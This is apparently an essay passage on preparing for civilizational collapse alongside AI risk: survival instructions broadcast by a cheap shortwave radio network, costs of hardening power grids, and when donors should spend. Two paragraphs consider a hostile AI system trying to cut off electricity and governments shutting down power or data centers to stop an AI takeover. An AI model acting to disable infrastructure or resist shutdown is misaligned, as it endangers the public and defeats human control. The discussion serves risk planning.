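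Most of the calculations so far assume that humanity has a very long future if it gets through the present danger, which Thorstad thinks is probably wrong. If the risk of extinction stayed at 20% a century forever, the expected future would be worth only as much as four centuries like this one. A collapse that wiped out all the value of the next two centuries would remove 36% of that total. On this view, the misery of the collapse itself matters far more than what might happen thousands of years later.

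### Preparations that help under most views

Some preparations are worth making whether or not AI comes first. Denkenberger and colleagues would start by collecting instructions for making hand tools and animal-drawn farm tools, and giving them to governments and to people who keep unplugged shortwave radios, which would cost very little. A backup radio network would cost about $5 million. Ten large shortwave stations would transmit across oceans to 4,000 small receivers with their own power supplies, and 80% of the world's population would be within a day's walk of a receiver. In the first days, the stations would broadcast news that a plan existed and instructions for finding safe water. Later broadcasts would cover making hand tools, farming without machines and hitching animals to cars.

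Someone would have to prepare these messages beforehand and test the instructions on people with no relevant experience. Governments would also need plans for moving people closer to food. These preparations would save lives in any collapse. They would also help keep cities, governments and experts in place, which would give a second attempt at AI a better chance of going well.

It would also help civilization recover sooner, so AI might return sooner. That could worry someone who thinks a long delay would make AI safer, though a delay without safety research would do little to reduce the risk.

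Protecting the grid would prevent a collapse instead of softening it, but it costs far more. The study estimates that protecting against solar storms and electromagnetic pulses would cost roughly $20 billion for the US grid and around $100 billion for the world's, not counting defenses against cyberattacks. Those defenses would also make it harder for a hostile AI system to shut off the power. Big construction projects would take years, though, and might not be finished before advanced AI arrives if the shortest forecasts are right.

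People who fear an AI takeover have a further reason to prepare for losing electricity. If a government had to cut power over a wide area to stop an AI system, far fewer people would die in a society that could supply food and water without it. Shutting down only the data centers would do much less harm, so governments should plan for that first. But preparation could make leaders too willing to accept a blackout, or make operators less careful about protecting the grid. The study allows for such complacency but assumes that its effect is offset on average, because terrorists might also see less point in attacking a society that could cope.

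Writing down safety methods, including the ones that failed, would help AI developers now and anyone who had to start again. Preventing nuclear war and engineered pandemics would help before and after advanced AI is developed, and would save lives even if every argument about a second attempt were wrong.

Donors also have to decide when to spend. Denkenberger and colleagues would spend most of their roughly $40 million within a few years, because a collapse could happen at any time. MacAskill sees some reason to save other money until after advanced AI arrives, since there could still be setbacks to prevent. One of his readers objected that a world with aligned AI would probably be so rich that today's savings would add little, and that a collapse would probably wipe out those savings. That is a good reason to buy radios and print manuals now.
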